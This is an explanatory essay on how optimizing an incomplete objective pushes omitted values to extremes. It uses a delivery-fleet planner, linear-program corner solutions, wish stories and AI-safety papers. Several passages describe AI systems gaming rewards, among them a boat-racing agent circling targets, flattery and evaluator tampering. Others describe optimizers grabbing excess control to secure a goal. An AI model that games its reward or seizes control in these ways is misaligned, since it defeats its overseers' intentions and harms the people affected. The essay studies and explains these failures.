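# Incomplete objectives: what optimization does to the values an objective leaves out

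## What does it mean for an objective to leave something out?

An incomplete objective is a goal that includes only some of the things that matter to the people who set it. People often set such goals, both for machines and for each other. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives these examples: schools aim at test scores because education is hard to measure, governments track GDP instead of welfare, and someone trying to get healthier counts steps. People usually don't consider this dangerous. A rough measure is often more useful than a complete account of what matters, which nobody can write down.

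The worry is that a strong enough search for states of the world that score well on an incomplete goal will use up whatever the goal doesn't mention, so that better optimization eventually makes things worse for the people who asked for it. Artificial intelligence researchers have stated this most sharply, but economists and legal scholars had already spent decades on a similar problem, contracts that don't cover everything the parties want.

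### A delivery fleet

Suppose a parcel company uses a planning program to run its vans and gives it one instruction, to cut delivery times. The program chooses the routes, the loading order and the shift lengths. The instruction leaves out road safety, noise in residential streets and the drivers' rest.

Delivery speed is the *objective* here, the quantity the program searches for ways to increase, and the program is the *optimizer*. An optimizer is anything that searches for and brings about states that score higher on an objective, so a website's ranking algorithm and a firm pursuing profit are also optimizers. *True utility* is how good a state is by everything the people concerned care about, and these people include the drivers and anyone trying to sleep along the route. It depends on many *attributes*, which are single features of the world such as speed, safety, quiet and rest. By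 convention, more of an attribute is better, so the list includes quiet instead of noise. Speed is a *named attribute* because it is in the instruction, while safety, quiet and rest are *omitted attributes*. Speed is also a *proxy*, because the company uses it in place of true utility, which it could not write into a program.

The company owns only so many vans and the day has only so many hours. The *feasible set* is the set of states that resources and physical limits allow. Each attribute also has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. For example, a driver's rest cannot fall below zero.

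Most of this vocabulary goes back to a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the model to find out when an incomplete objective does harm, and proved that under certain conditions the loss in it has no limit. They write "unmentioned" for "omitted", and Neth writes "features" for "attributes".

A value can also enter the program as a constraint. If the law caps shifts and the company builds the cap in as a hard limit, rest is still missing from the objective, but the program cannot reduce it below the legal minimum. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), which examines the value judgments behind optimization models, calls such limits values-driven constraints and gives fairness as a common case. So an attribute is completely unprotected only when both the objective and the constraints leave it out.

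How hard the program searches also matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as something that takes an objective, a starting probability distribution over possible states, and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As k grows the expected score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states that score close to the maximum. One such optimizer multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the state's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For the fleet, a small k makes quick days somewhat more likely, and a very large k makes the quickest feasible day almost certain, whatever else happens on that day.

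### Russell's sentence and its three claims

Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), considers a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable, as in the story of King Midas.

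"Often" allows for exceptions, and "unconstrained" excludes variables that a rule or a physical limit holds in place. The statement still contains three claims: that omitted variables move, that they move to extremes, and that the result is bad. Each of the first two can be true while the next is false.

Optimization pushes on an omitted variable only when changing that variable affects the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase in its path. An objective that covers only one aspect of the surroundings gives the others no weight, so even a tiny gain in score outweighs a large disruption to them. Drivers' rest is like the vase because it takes hours that could go to driving. The color of the vans doesn't affect the score, so the program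 isn't pushed to change it. Some omitted attributes may even improve. A van with sound brakes spends less time off the road, so the program might schedule maintenance and make the fleet safer, even though safety isn't in the objective.

An optimizer can change an omitted variable without pushing it to an extreme. A planner that trims ten minutes from a lunch break, for example, does little harm. The wiki entry *Edge instantiation* explains why the change might not stay small, using the example of a machine that maximizes the number of smiling faces. The machine gets the highest count by making the faces as small as possible. The problem is partly that the word "smile" is ambiguous, but also that the highest-scoring solution systematically tends to lie at an edge of the range of solutions. Russell's sentence doesn't specify which edge, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, omitted attributes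 fall to their minimum values.

Neth splits the argument into two premises: maximizing the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their minimum, and it is bad if they are all at their minimum. Within the model, a proof establishes only the first premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their own result "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if the vans pass only empty warehouses at night, quiet there can fall to its minimum without anyone losing anything of value. "Bad" is also ambiguous, since it can mean worse than the best state the company could have reached or worse than the state it started from. A fleet that was slow and chaotic before the program arrived might fall far short of the best state and still leave everyone better off than before.

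### Why people do not simply write the rest down

The company could try adding safety, quiet and rest to the instruction, but it would have trouble finishing the list of things that matter. The best account of this problem comes from the study of contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but it omits exceptions both parties would have wanted, which would excuse the seller if a hurricane destroys the crop and the buyer if the peas arrive rotten.

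Some of these gaps arise because the drafters did not foresee the hurricane, and perhaps could not have foreseen everything like it. Others are deliberate, because working out and writing down terms for every unlikely case takes more effort than it seems worth. A contract may also leave out things that nobody can observe, or that one party can observe but no court could verify. For a machine, the counterpart is a reward that engineers do not know how to implement. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which shifts the question from how to avoid incompleteness to how much harm it does.

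Attributes are probably left out of an objective mainly because they are hard to measure, so the omissions are far from a random sample of what people value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, which leaves out diversity and well-being.

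In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure in bits how much information it takes to specify an objective. They show that any fixed-length message from which a machine could construct the proxy reward must be at least as long as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which is roughly how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under the conditions of their model, specifying an objective that stays safe when a very capable agent pursues it would take an impractically long message. Observing what people do doesn't easily solve this problem either. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior alone does not reveal the preferences of an agent who is not fully rational.

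In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) contrasts the real world with artificial settings such as Go, where the rules define winning and the objective can be complete.

### Errors and loopholes are different faults

An objective can also go wrong when it leaves nothing out. Suppose the company adds safety to its objective and estimates it with a model fitted to a few hundred accident reports. The estimate is decent on average but far too high for some roads. A program that compares thousands of schedules will tend to pick ones whose safety the model overestimates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a score of this kind as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn reward in the data, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the score is aligned. Selecting for high r partly selects for high s, and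 the paper gives a small example where training on such a score lowers the true acceptance rate even though the score had looked predictive.

A single error in an agent's values can be enough to make a strong optimizer choose a bad outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which together have four possible settings. The agent's values agree with human values on three of them. The fourth makes the trains collide. People rate it 0, but the agent's value function gives it 1, its highest score, so a strong optimizer picks it.

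A loophole is a way to improve a measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. If a parcel counts as delivered once someone scans it, and the scan can happen at the depot, recorded delivery times fall sharply while the parcels sit on a shelf. A fairly good way to tell a loophole from a pure omission is to check whether the attribute the objective names, here delivery speed, has really improved. With a pure omission, the parcels do arrive sooner but the drivers lose sleep, whereas with a loophole the parcels may arrive no sooner.

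Real cases do not always fit one category. OpenAI once rewarded a system with the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. The designers could be said to have left finishing out of the objective, or to have used an exploitable measure of racing well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from bugs and gaps in the environment, which they fix by closing them, but it calls the boundary fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, also lists neglect of unmeasured qualities separately from the exploitation of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead treats wordiness, flattery and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting a single "proxy gap".

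The single label is fine for someone auditing a system for any kind of trouble, but it obscures the argument about omission, which depends on the named attribute improving because the omitted one gets worse. A false scan at the depot doesn't involve this tradeoff, because it doesn't reduce any driver's sleep. The many documented loopholes are good evidence that optimizers reach high scores in ways nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that they reduce values missing from the objective.

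An objective can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly. Neth calls a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes a *subset proxy*, and points out that a *tradeoff proxy* may instead respond to all of them in too simple a way, for instance by giving speed and rest equal weight when people value them differently. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which even a proxy sensitive to every attribute leads to catastrophe.

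### What the argument needs

The argument assumes two things about the world. The first is that the attributes an objective names compete with those it omits for something, such as hours, money or road space. If the quickest vans were also the quietest, choosing vans for speed would also reduce noise. The second is that the omitted attributes can fall well below their current levels, with no constraint to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a correlation between proxy and target under ordinary conditions does not show that maximizing one maximizes the other. It also says that not every proxy becomes harmful, since the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

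The argument assumes that people value at least one omitted attribute so much that no attainable gain in the named ones makes up for its loss. Drivers' rest plausibly qualifies, because exhausted drivers crash and no improvement in delivery time makes up for that. Quiet nights don't qualify if residents would gladly give up every one of them for faster parcels, and in that case the trade does not wrong them.

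The optimizer also has to be strong and keep pursuing the same objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it eventually gets as close to the highest possible proxy score as the feasible set allows. Neth notes that the resulting claims concern the long run and don't establish how soon the damage comes. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of machines gaming their rewards have been benign, and that random or simple behavior is safe under the conditions of their model. Doing real damage takes skill that an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, does not have.

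A modest target does not always remove the danger. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds Russell's claim likely when a system maximizes without limit, and less obvious when it only has to make, say, fifteen widgets. But if the penalty for missing is the squared distance from fifteen, the expected score for an output v is −var(v) − (E(v) − 15)². Averaging fifteen makes the second term zero, but the score still improves as the variance shrinks. In an uncertain world, that can reward ever more control over anything that might disturb the output. A fleet program whose target was delivery in exactly one day would still score better with spare vans idling on every street and drivers on call all night.

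## What do King Midas and other wish stories show?

Writers on AI often use stories about wishes to explain the danger of an incomplete objective. Russell used the story of King Midas. The stories differ in what goes wrong, and modern retellings often change the endings, so the originals are worth checking.

### King Midas

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (translated by Brookes More, 1922), Midas feasts the drunken Silenus for ten days and then returns him to his foster-child, the god Bacchus. Bacchus lets Midas choose a reward. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and Bacchus agrees "with grief" because he sees that the choice is bad. Midas happily tries out his gift on a twig, a stone and an apple. Then his bread stiffens to gold in his hand and his wine turns to gold in his mouth. Hungry and parched, he admits his mistake and begs for release. Bacchus cancels the gift at once and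 sends him to wash at the source of a river near Sardis. Midas survives and goes to live in the woods, hating riches. Ovid's version has no daughter who turns to gold.

Writers on AI often say that Midas starves. Aristotle comes close to this version in the *Politics* when he asks how coin can be wealth if a man may have plenty of it "and yet perish with hunger, like Midas in the fable". This implies the death but doesn't narrate it. In Ellis's translation the link between hunger and Midas is even looser, because the sentence about hunger ends before Midas appears. The wish leaves out the same things whether or not Midas starves. He only misses a meal if a god is able and willing to undo the gift, and otherwise he dies.

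Aristotle argues that a household needs only a limited amount of wealth, but people who pursue money for its own sake accumulate it without limit. He says some even use medicine, which aims at health, to get rich. This is an early description of a proxy displacing the goal it was supposed to serve.

The Midas story is a clear case of omission. Midas gets real gold, so there is no loophole, but his food also turns to gold because he forgot to exclude it from his wish. The story has no optimizer, though. The golden touch applies one fixed rule to whatever Midas handles and doesn't search for ways to make more gold. Bacchus, who grants the wish, isn't malicious either. He understands that it will hurt Midas and regrets it, but grants it anyway.

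### The broom and the monkey's paw

The apprentice in Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice") orders a broom to fetch water for a bath while his master is out. The broom fills the tub and then every basin in the house. The apprentice has forgotten the word that turns it back into an ordinary broom, so he splits it with a hatchet, and both halves get up and carry water. The sorcerer comes home and dismisses the brooms with a few words.

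The story of the sorcerer's apprentice is mainly about having no way to stop. The order to fetch water doesn't mention keeping the floor dry, but the sorcerer could safely give it every day because he knows how to end it. The apprentice sees the problem early and knows exactly what he wants instead, but he can't stop the broom. It only does what he told it to do, though he calls it a creature from hell. His attempt to stop it with a hatchet also shows that interfering with a process one doesn't understand can make it worse.

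In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a sergeant-major brings an English family a dried paw that grants three wishes. Mr. White says, "It seems to me I've got all I want," but wishes for two hundred pounds when his son Herbert suggests it. The next day a man from Herbert's employer tells the parents that factory machinery has killed Herbert, and offers them two hundred pounds in compensation. Later Mrs. White makes her husband wish Herbert alive again. When something knocks at the door that night, Mr. White uses the third wish, which Jacobs never states, and the knocking stops.

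White's wish omits his son's life much as Midas's wish omits food. People making a wish think of what they lack, so they easily forget to protect what they already have. The paw is a poor model of an optimizer, though, because its spell was meant to harm. A holy man put it there to show that people who interfere with fate do so "to their sorrow". Two hundred pounds could have reached the Whites in many harmless ways, and a process indifferent to Herbert would have had no particular reason to pick the one that killed him. The wish also asks for a fixed and fairly small sum, so nothing in it pushes toward an extreme.

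### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied these tales to automation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The paper retells the stories of the apprentice and the monkey's paw, but not Midas, and describes the magic in them as "literal-minded". It then gives two versions involving machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from a war game may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if its rules don't match what the country wants.

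Wiener warns that when a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people can't intervene in time, they should check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The bottle factory example depends on both a wrong purpose and a failure to intervene in time, because an owner who checked the warehouse every Friday would lose a week's production at most. Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for such checks, and noted that the apprentice might have drowned while looking up the right charm in his master's library.

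In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener states the problem of omission more directly when he writes that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". People usually get what they want through feedback, by comparing each step with what they expected and turning back when needed. A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes that protection. Wiener would not want to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. Failsafe devices don't reassure him much either, since engineers can design them only for dangers they already recognize. He also thinks people's partial view of their own purposes has done relatively little harm because they lacked the technical power to act on it fully.

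Wiener is less careful with the stories than with his argument. He has the sorcerer order the boy to fetch water and scold him afterwards, whereas Goethe's apprentice acts on his own initiative and the sorcerer speaks only to the brooms. Wiener also lists the Arabian Nights tale of the fisherman and the genie among his examples of literal-minded magic, but the fisherman doesn't wish for anything. The genie has decided to kill whoever frees him, so the danger comes from malice rather than a faulty objective.

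### The outcome pump and perverse instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote a wish story without a malicious granter, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, your elderly mother is in a burning building and you own an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you select your mother's body with a scanner and set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air. The pump has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which you press it, but a burning beam crushes you before you can.

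The pump gives each outcome a new probability proportional to its old probability times the chance that the pump does not reset that outcome. If the pump resets heads 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. The pump is the same kind of optimizer that Cross and colleagues define.

The story depends on a very strong preference for distance as well as an incomplete wish. Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter would have had a one in ten chance of rescuing your mother, and the gas main a one in a million chance of exploding. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump favors it by more than 100,000 to 1. If the pump favors it by only 10 to 1, the rescue is still 10,000 times as likely.

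A pump that strong illustrates omission better than the older tales do, because it only searches among possible futures, with no wish to hurt anyone and no words to misread. Patching the wish doesn't help much. If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The story makes this plausible for a very powerful pump, but it doesn't show that a weak pump with a few sensible limits would be dangerous.

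In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal while violating its programmers' intentions. His example is a machine that must make people smile and does so by paralyzing their facial muscles. The philosopher John Danaher, in an analysis on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes the problem to human biases and filters. Programmers picture the machine telling jokes because other methods don't occur to them, but a machine without those filters may consider every method.

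In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner identifies a weak point in the definition. People use AI largely to find solutions they haven't thought of, so they can hardly have intended those solutions. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, its Move 37 in the second game astonished everyone, including its makers. AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, yet nobody would call the move perverse. Wolf-Brenner suggests that "unintended" may need to be distinguished from "unanticipated." A better test is probably whether the solution damages something people care about, as paralyzing their faces does and Move 37 did not.

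### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Several critics think these scenarios contradict themselves, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that nobody wants paralyzed faces. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that a system that pursued one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent and empower it. He also counts working out what a speaker means as part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related complaint about Russell's warnings in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), where she blames "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence" for much of the discussion of superhuman AI.

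Richard Loosemore goes furthest. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he calls the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent and expects such a system to detect the fault in itself immediately. He has also argued that a machine unable to distinguish human pleasure from a compulsory dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful.

The standard reply is that understanding an intention is different from being motivated by it. Bostrom allows that his machine may know what the programmers meant, but its goal is the one they wrote down. It would contradict itself only if its goal were to do what they meant. Similarly, workers who follow every rule to the letter to slow down a factory know exactly what the manager wants. Bacchus also knew what was good for Midas, but he granted the wish as Midas made it. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the outcome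 pump was meant to show how much information human values contain, and so how much a machine would have to be made to want. He says it was never meant to show that a superintelligence couldn't understand those values.

The critics' predictions have partly come true. Current language models are good at working out what people mean from loose and incomplete requests. If someone asks one for help getting an elderly woman out of a burning building, it suggests ways to get her out alive. A capable assistant therefore seems much less likely to cause a disaster by misreading a plain request than it did when Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote.

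Language models gained a good understanding of human wishes before becoming very capable, so developers can use that understanding while they are still shaping a system's behavior, though how much of it reaches the training signal is a separate question. This also weakens an argument that defenders of the wish stories used to make. They said programmers couldn't simply tell a machine to do what they meant, because it would understand the instruction only once it was very capable, when its goals might already be fixed.

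The distinction between knowing and caring still holds. A model trained only to cut delivery times could explain why a schedule would exhaust the drivers and then produce that schedule. Many optimizers don't interpret requests at all. A ranking algorithm, for example, is built to increase a number, regardless of what anyone meant by it. The distinction answers Loosemore's charge of incoherence by showing that a machine could understand people and still harm them, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen. It also doesn't answer Pinker's claim that no sensible society would empower a single-minded system, which is harder to assess because it concerns the judgment of the people who build and deploy the system.

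### What a story can establish

A story can refute a general claim by describing one coherent exception. The story of Midas is a counterexample to the claim that getting exactly what you asked for can't hurt you. The outcome pump shows how such harm could happen without malice or a misunderstanding. Stories can also reveal gaps in an instruction by bringing to mind methods of carrying it out that its author would never have considered.

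Wish stories are poor evidence of how likely the harm is, because the writer chooses the outcome and wishes that turn out well make dull stories. Many tales also add a character with a will of its own. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. That criticism applies to the vengeful genie but hardly to Yudkowsky's pump, which has no mind. Even so, the pump explodes the building because Yudkowsky decided that it would. Expecting the same from real optimizers requires a reason to think that the states scoring highest on an objective tend to be bad for the things it leaves out.

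## Why would an optimizer push an omitted variable to an extreme?

According to optimization theory, if an omitted variable uses up a resource that could otherwise raise the score, the highest-scoring state has as little of that variable as the limits allow. The argument is short enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see where it fails.

### Corner solutions

Suppose a van crew has ten hours a day to split among express parcels (x hours), ordinary parcels (y hours) and rest (z hours). An hour of express work earns 3 points and an hour of ordinary work earns 2, so the planning program maximizes 3x + 2y, subject to x + y + z ≤ 10 and x, y, z ≥ 0. Rest is an omitted attribute because it takes up hours but earns no points, and its minimum is zero.

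The feasible plans form a solid with four corners. Doing nothing and resting all day both score 0, ten hours of ordinary parcels score 20, and ten hours of express parcels score 30. The best plan is therefore x = 10 and y = z = 0. This is a *corner solution*, an optimum at which some variable is at the edge of its allowed range.

Checking the corners was enough because this is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the variables. MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* state that if the feasible set has flat sides and contains no straight line that is endless in both directions, then either the score can improve without limit or some corner is optimal. Here the floors at zero rule out endless lines, and the ten-hour day keeps the score finite. The idea behind this theorem is that from any plan that isn't a corner, an optimizer can move both ways along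 some straight line without breaking a limit. The score changes at a constant rate along that line, so at least one direction doesn't lower it. The optimizer can move in that direction until it hits a limit, then repeat the process within that limit until it reaches a corner.

The theorem allows optima that aren't corners. Brown University's *APMA 1210 Lecture 5* (2022) notes that if the objective is constant, every feasible point is a solution. If express and ordinary work both earned 3 points, every way of dividing the ten hours between them would tie, but none would include any rest.

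One of the first problems solved this way was finding the cheapest adequate diet. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) describes how the economist George Stigler looked for one using 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the exact answer, a diet costing $39.69 a year. A corner solution has at most as many nonzero quantities as the problem has requirements, so the cheapest diet needs no more than nine of the 77 foods. Professional dietitians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler noted that spending only slightly more than the minimum would buy much more variety, but the minimum-cost diet leaves it out because variety isn't in the objective.

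### What diminishing returns protect

The crew's best plan also has no ordinary parcels, even though the objective includes them, because the tenth hour of express work adds as much to the score as the first. Suppose instead that the program maximizes √x + √y, so that each extra hour on one kind of parcel adds less than the hour before. The program then splits the time equally, with x = y = 5, and scores about 4.47, compared with 3.16 for ten hours of express parcels alone. Rest is still zero, because an hour of it would leave 4.5 hours for each kind of parcel and lower the score to 4.24.

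People may well have diminishing returns to rest too. If true utility is √x + √y + √z, the best plan gives three hours and twenty minutes to each activity. Starting from the program's plan, the first 36 seconds of rest would add 0.1 to true utility and take only about 0.002 off the score. The program still won't schedule them because its objective has no term for rest, and diminishing returns protect a variable only when the objective includes it.

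Even if the objective includes a variable, an optimizer can still set it to zero when its first units add too little value. A square-root term avoids this because its slope is infinite at zero. But with 20·ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), an extra hour of express work is still worth about 1.8 points when x = 10, while the first hour of ordinary work is worth less than 1, so y stays at zero.

In general, an optimizer cuts the time given to an omitted variable because that time could raise the score elsewhere. Economists use the term "shadow price" for how much the best score would rise per extra hour in the day. It is 3 points in the linear example and about 0.22 in the square-root one. An activity gets more hours as long as it adds at least that much per hour. An omitted variable adds nothing, so it gets as few hours as possible whenever the shadow price is positive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove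 the general version for their model by showing that a little of any omitted attribute above its floor could be swapped for a higher score.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimization trades arbitrarily large losses in omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. An exact maximizer would accept such trades, but that doesn't mean they are always available. In the linear example, giving up an hour of rest gains 3 points, which is not an arbitrarily small gain.

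Engineers often find that real optima lie away from the edges. One of *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design* is "Distrust assertions that the optimum is at an extreme point." Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, explains that nature is often roughly linear over a useful range but nonlinear at the extremes, which moves the optimum back toward the middle. An optimum at an extreme may therefore mean that the model is unrealistic. One reader replied that this impression may be a selection effect, because people find problems with boundary answers too boring to think of as optimization problems. Still, a schedule with exactly zero rest is a good reason to check what the objective left out.

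### Cases where the push is missing or reversed

An exact maximizer sets an omitted variable to a level that allows the highest score, so we can predict its choice by comparing the best attainable score at each level. With z hours of rest, that score is 3(10 − z) in the linear example and √(2(10 − z)) in the square-root example. Both fall steadily as z rises from 0 to 10, so the maximizer picks zero. If the variable is linked to the objective in another way, the best score can change differently as the variable rises.

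| Link to the objective | Best attainable score as the variable rises | Where an exact maximizer leaves the variable | Fleet example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a resource the objective can always use | Falls throughout | At its floor | Drivers' rest |
| No link | Stays level | Anywhere | Color of the vans |
| Helps the objective up to a point | Rises, then falls | In between | Brake maintenance |
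| Uses a resource the objective has to spare | Stays level, then falls | Anywhere on the level stretch | Rest after the last delivery |
| A harm that comes with a higher score | Rises throughout | At its highest possible level | Exhaust fumes |

When a variable has no link to the objective, all its values tie, and the value returned depends on the solution method. Suppose the program must choose the brightness of the vans' paint on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Interior point and dual simplex gave different results* (Devin063, 2019), an IBM forum thread about a problem with several optimal solutions, a reply said that simplex algorithms, which search the corners, always return a corner, which here would be 0 or 10. Barrier methods move through the interior and arrive at a central point of the tied solutions, here 5, according to *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, a support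 page from the software maker Gurobi. An extreme value can therefore come from the choice of algorithm rather than from the objective. Even a small effect on the objective would break the tie, so if white vans needed slightly less washing, an exact maximizer would paint every van white.

Brake maintenance also improves safety, but the program schedules it only as long as it adds driving time. Suppose the first hour of maintenance each week prevents three hours of breakdowns, the second prevents ninety minutes and the third prevents thirty. The program schedules two hours. It leaves out the third, which would take up more driving time than it saves, even if that hour would prevent a fatal crash every year.

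Past records may not show which kind of link a variable has. Crews that rested more may have delivered faster only because they had easier routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that such a correlation differs from the expected consequences of a policy. The company would therefore have to find out what happens when the program itself changes the crews' rest.

An objective that can be fully satisfied seems to offer more protection, provided success is certain. If the day's parcels take six hours and the program gets full marks once they all arrive, any amount of rest from zero to four hours earns the same score. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the head of an institute that studies advanced AI, gives the example of a broom that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If the broom assigns a 99.9% probability to the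 cauldron being full and has resources to spare, it can raise its expected score by fetching more water in case there is a leak. Similarly, the fleet program could use the four spare hours for backup runs.

Making extra reward less valuable doesn't solve this, because the agent still tries to maximize reward. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point and suggests a score that falls once the agent has enough. The squared penalty in the widget example works this way, but it only discourages overshooting, not excessive control. Penalizing the program for every paid hour would discourage backup runs, but it would also penalize paid rest.

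When the omitted variable is a harm, the optimizer pushes it up. If running the engines while unloading saves time and the objective doesn't mention fumes, the program runs the engines as much as it can, and pollution rises to the limit set by the engines or the law. Under the convention that more of an attribute is better, we would measure clean air instead, and the same change would be a fall toward its minimum. Whether a variable goes to its maximum or minimum therefore depends partly on whether people describe it as a good or a harm.

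George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, ran into this problem when he tried to lose weight in the 1950s. According to Conversable Economist, he had a computer choose among more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. To avoid hunger, he maximized the weight of the food minus its water content. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar because his source mistakenly listed vinegar as containing no water. The next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements had no limit on salt because, his doctor said, most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

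Dantzig set a maximum of three bouillon cubes, and the next menu included two pounds of bran a day. When he limited the bran, the menu switched to two pounds of molasses. *Edge instantiation* describes the same pattern in hypothetical AI systems, where ruling out one extreme solution tends to produce another extreme rather than the normal result people wanted. Dantzig's wife, Anne, eventually wrote her own menu using some of the computer's ideas, and he lost 22 pounds.

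An optimizer will push an omitted variable to an extreme, as Russell says it often does, when the best attainable score keeps falling, or keeps rising, as the variable increases across its allowed range. The score keeps falling whenever the variable uses a resource that the optimizer could always use to raise the score instead. An intermediate level can be best only if the variable helps the score at some levels and hurts it at others, as maintenance does, or if several levels tie for the best score. How often real values compete with objectives for resources is an empirical question. "Extreme" here means a limit of the allowed range, such as a legal minimum of rest.

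### Optimizers that stop short

This section has so far assumed an exact maximizer, which finds the best feasible plan. Most real optimizers stop earlier. MIRI uses the term "sorta-argmax" for a program that picks a relatively high-scoring action in the time it has. For such partial optimizers, the theory can often predict which way an omitted variable will move but not where it will end up.

In another version of the linear example, the crew starts with two hours of each activity and wastes the other four in queues at the depot. A program that always changes the plan in the direction that raises the score fastest first turns the queueing time into 2.4 more hours of express work and 1.6 more of ordinary work, while rest stays at two hours. The program starts taking hours from rest only once the day is full, and it reaches x = 6, y = 4 and z = 0. It then replaces ordinary parcels with express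 ones until x = 10.

The score rises from 10 to 20.4, then 26, then 30. If each of the two hours of rest is worth 6 points to the people concerned, true utility rises from 22 to 32.4, falls to 26, then rises to 30. Someone who checked after the first stage would see only an improvement. The crew's final plan is better than the original but worse than the one after the first stage.

The same geometry applies to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) represent each behavior as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. When there are finitely many situations and actions, the possible behaviors form a solid with flat sides, and expected reward is linear on it, so finding the best behavior is a linear program. If the directions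 that increase the proxy and the true reward fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises the true reward at first. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn, and the true reward may start to fall.

In the paper's tests on small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated environments, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure is poor evidence of how often omission does harm, because the proxies mixed two random rewards instead of leaving values out. The paper's rule for stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Marklund and colleagues also find that limited optimization can help. In their model, at least one proxy that is too short to be safe for a very capable agent still improves on the current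 state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

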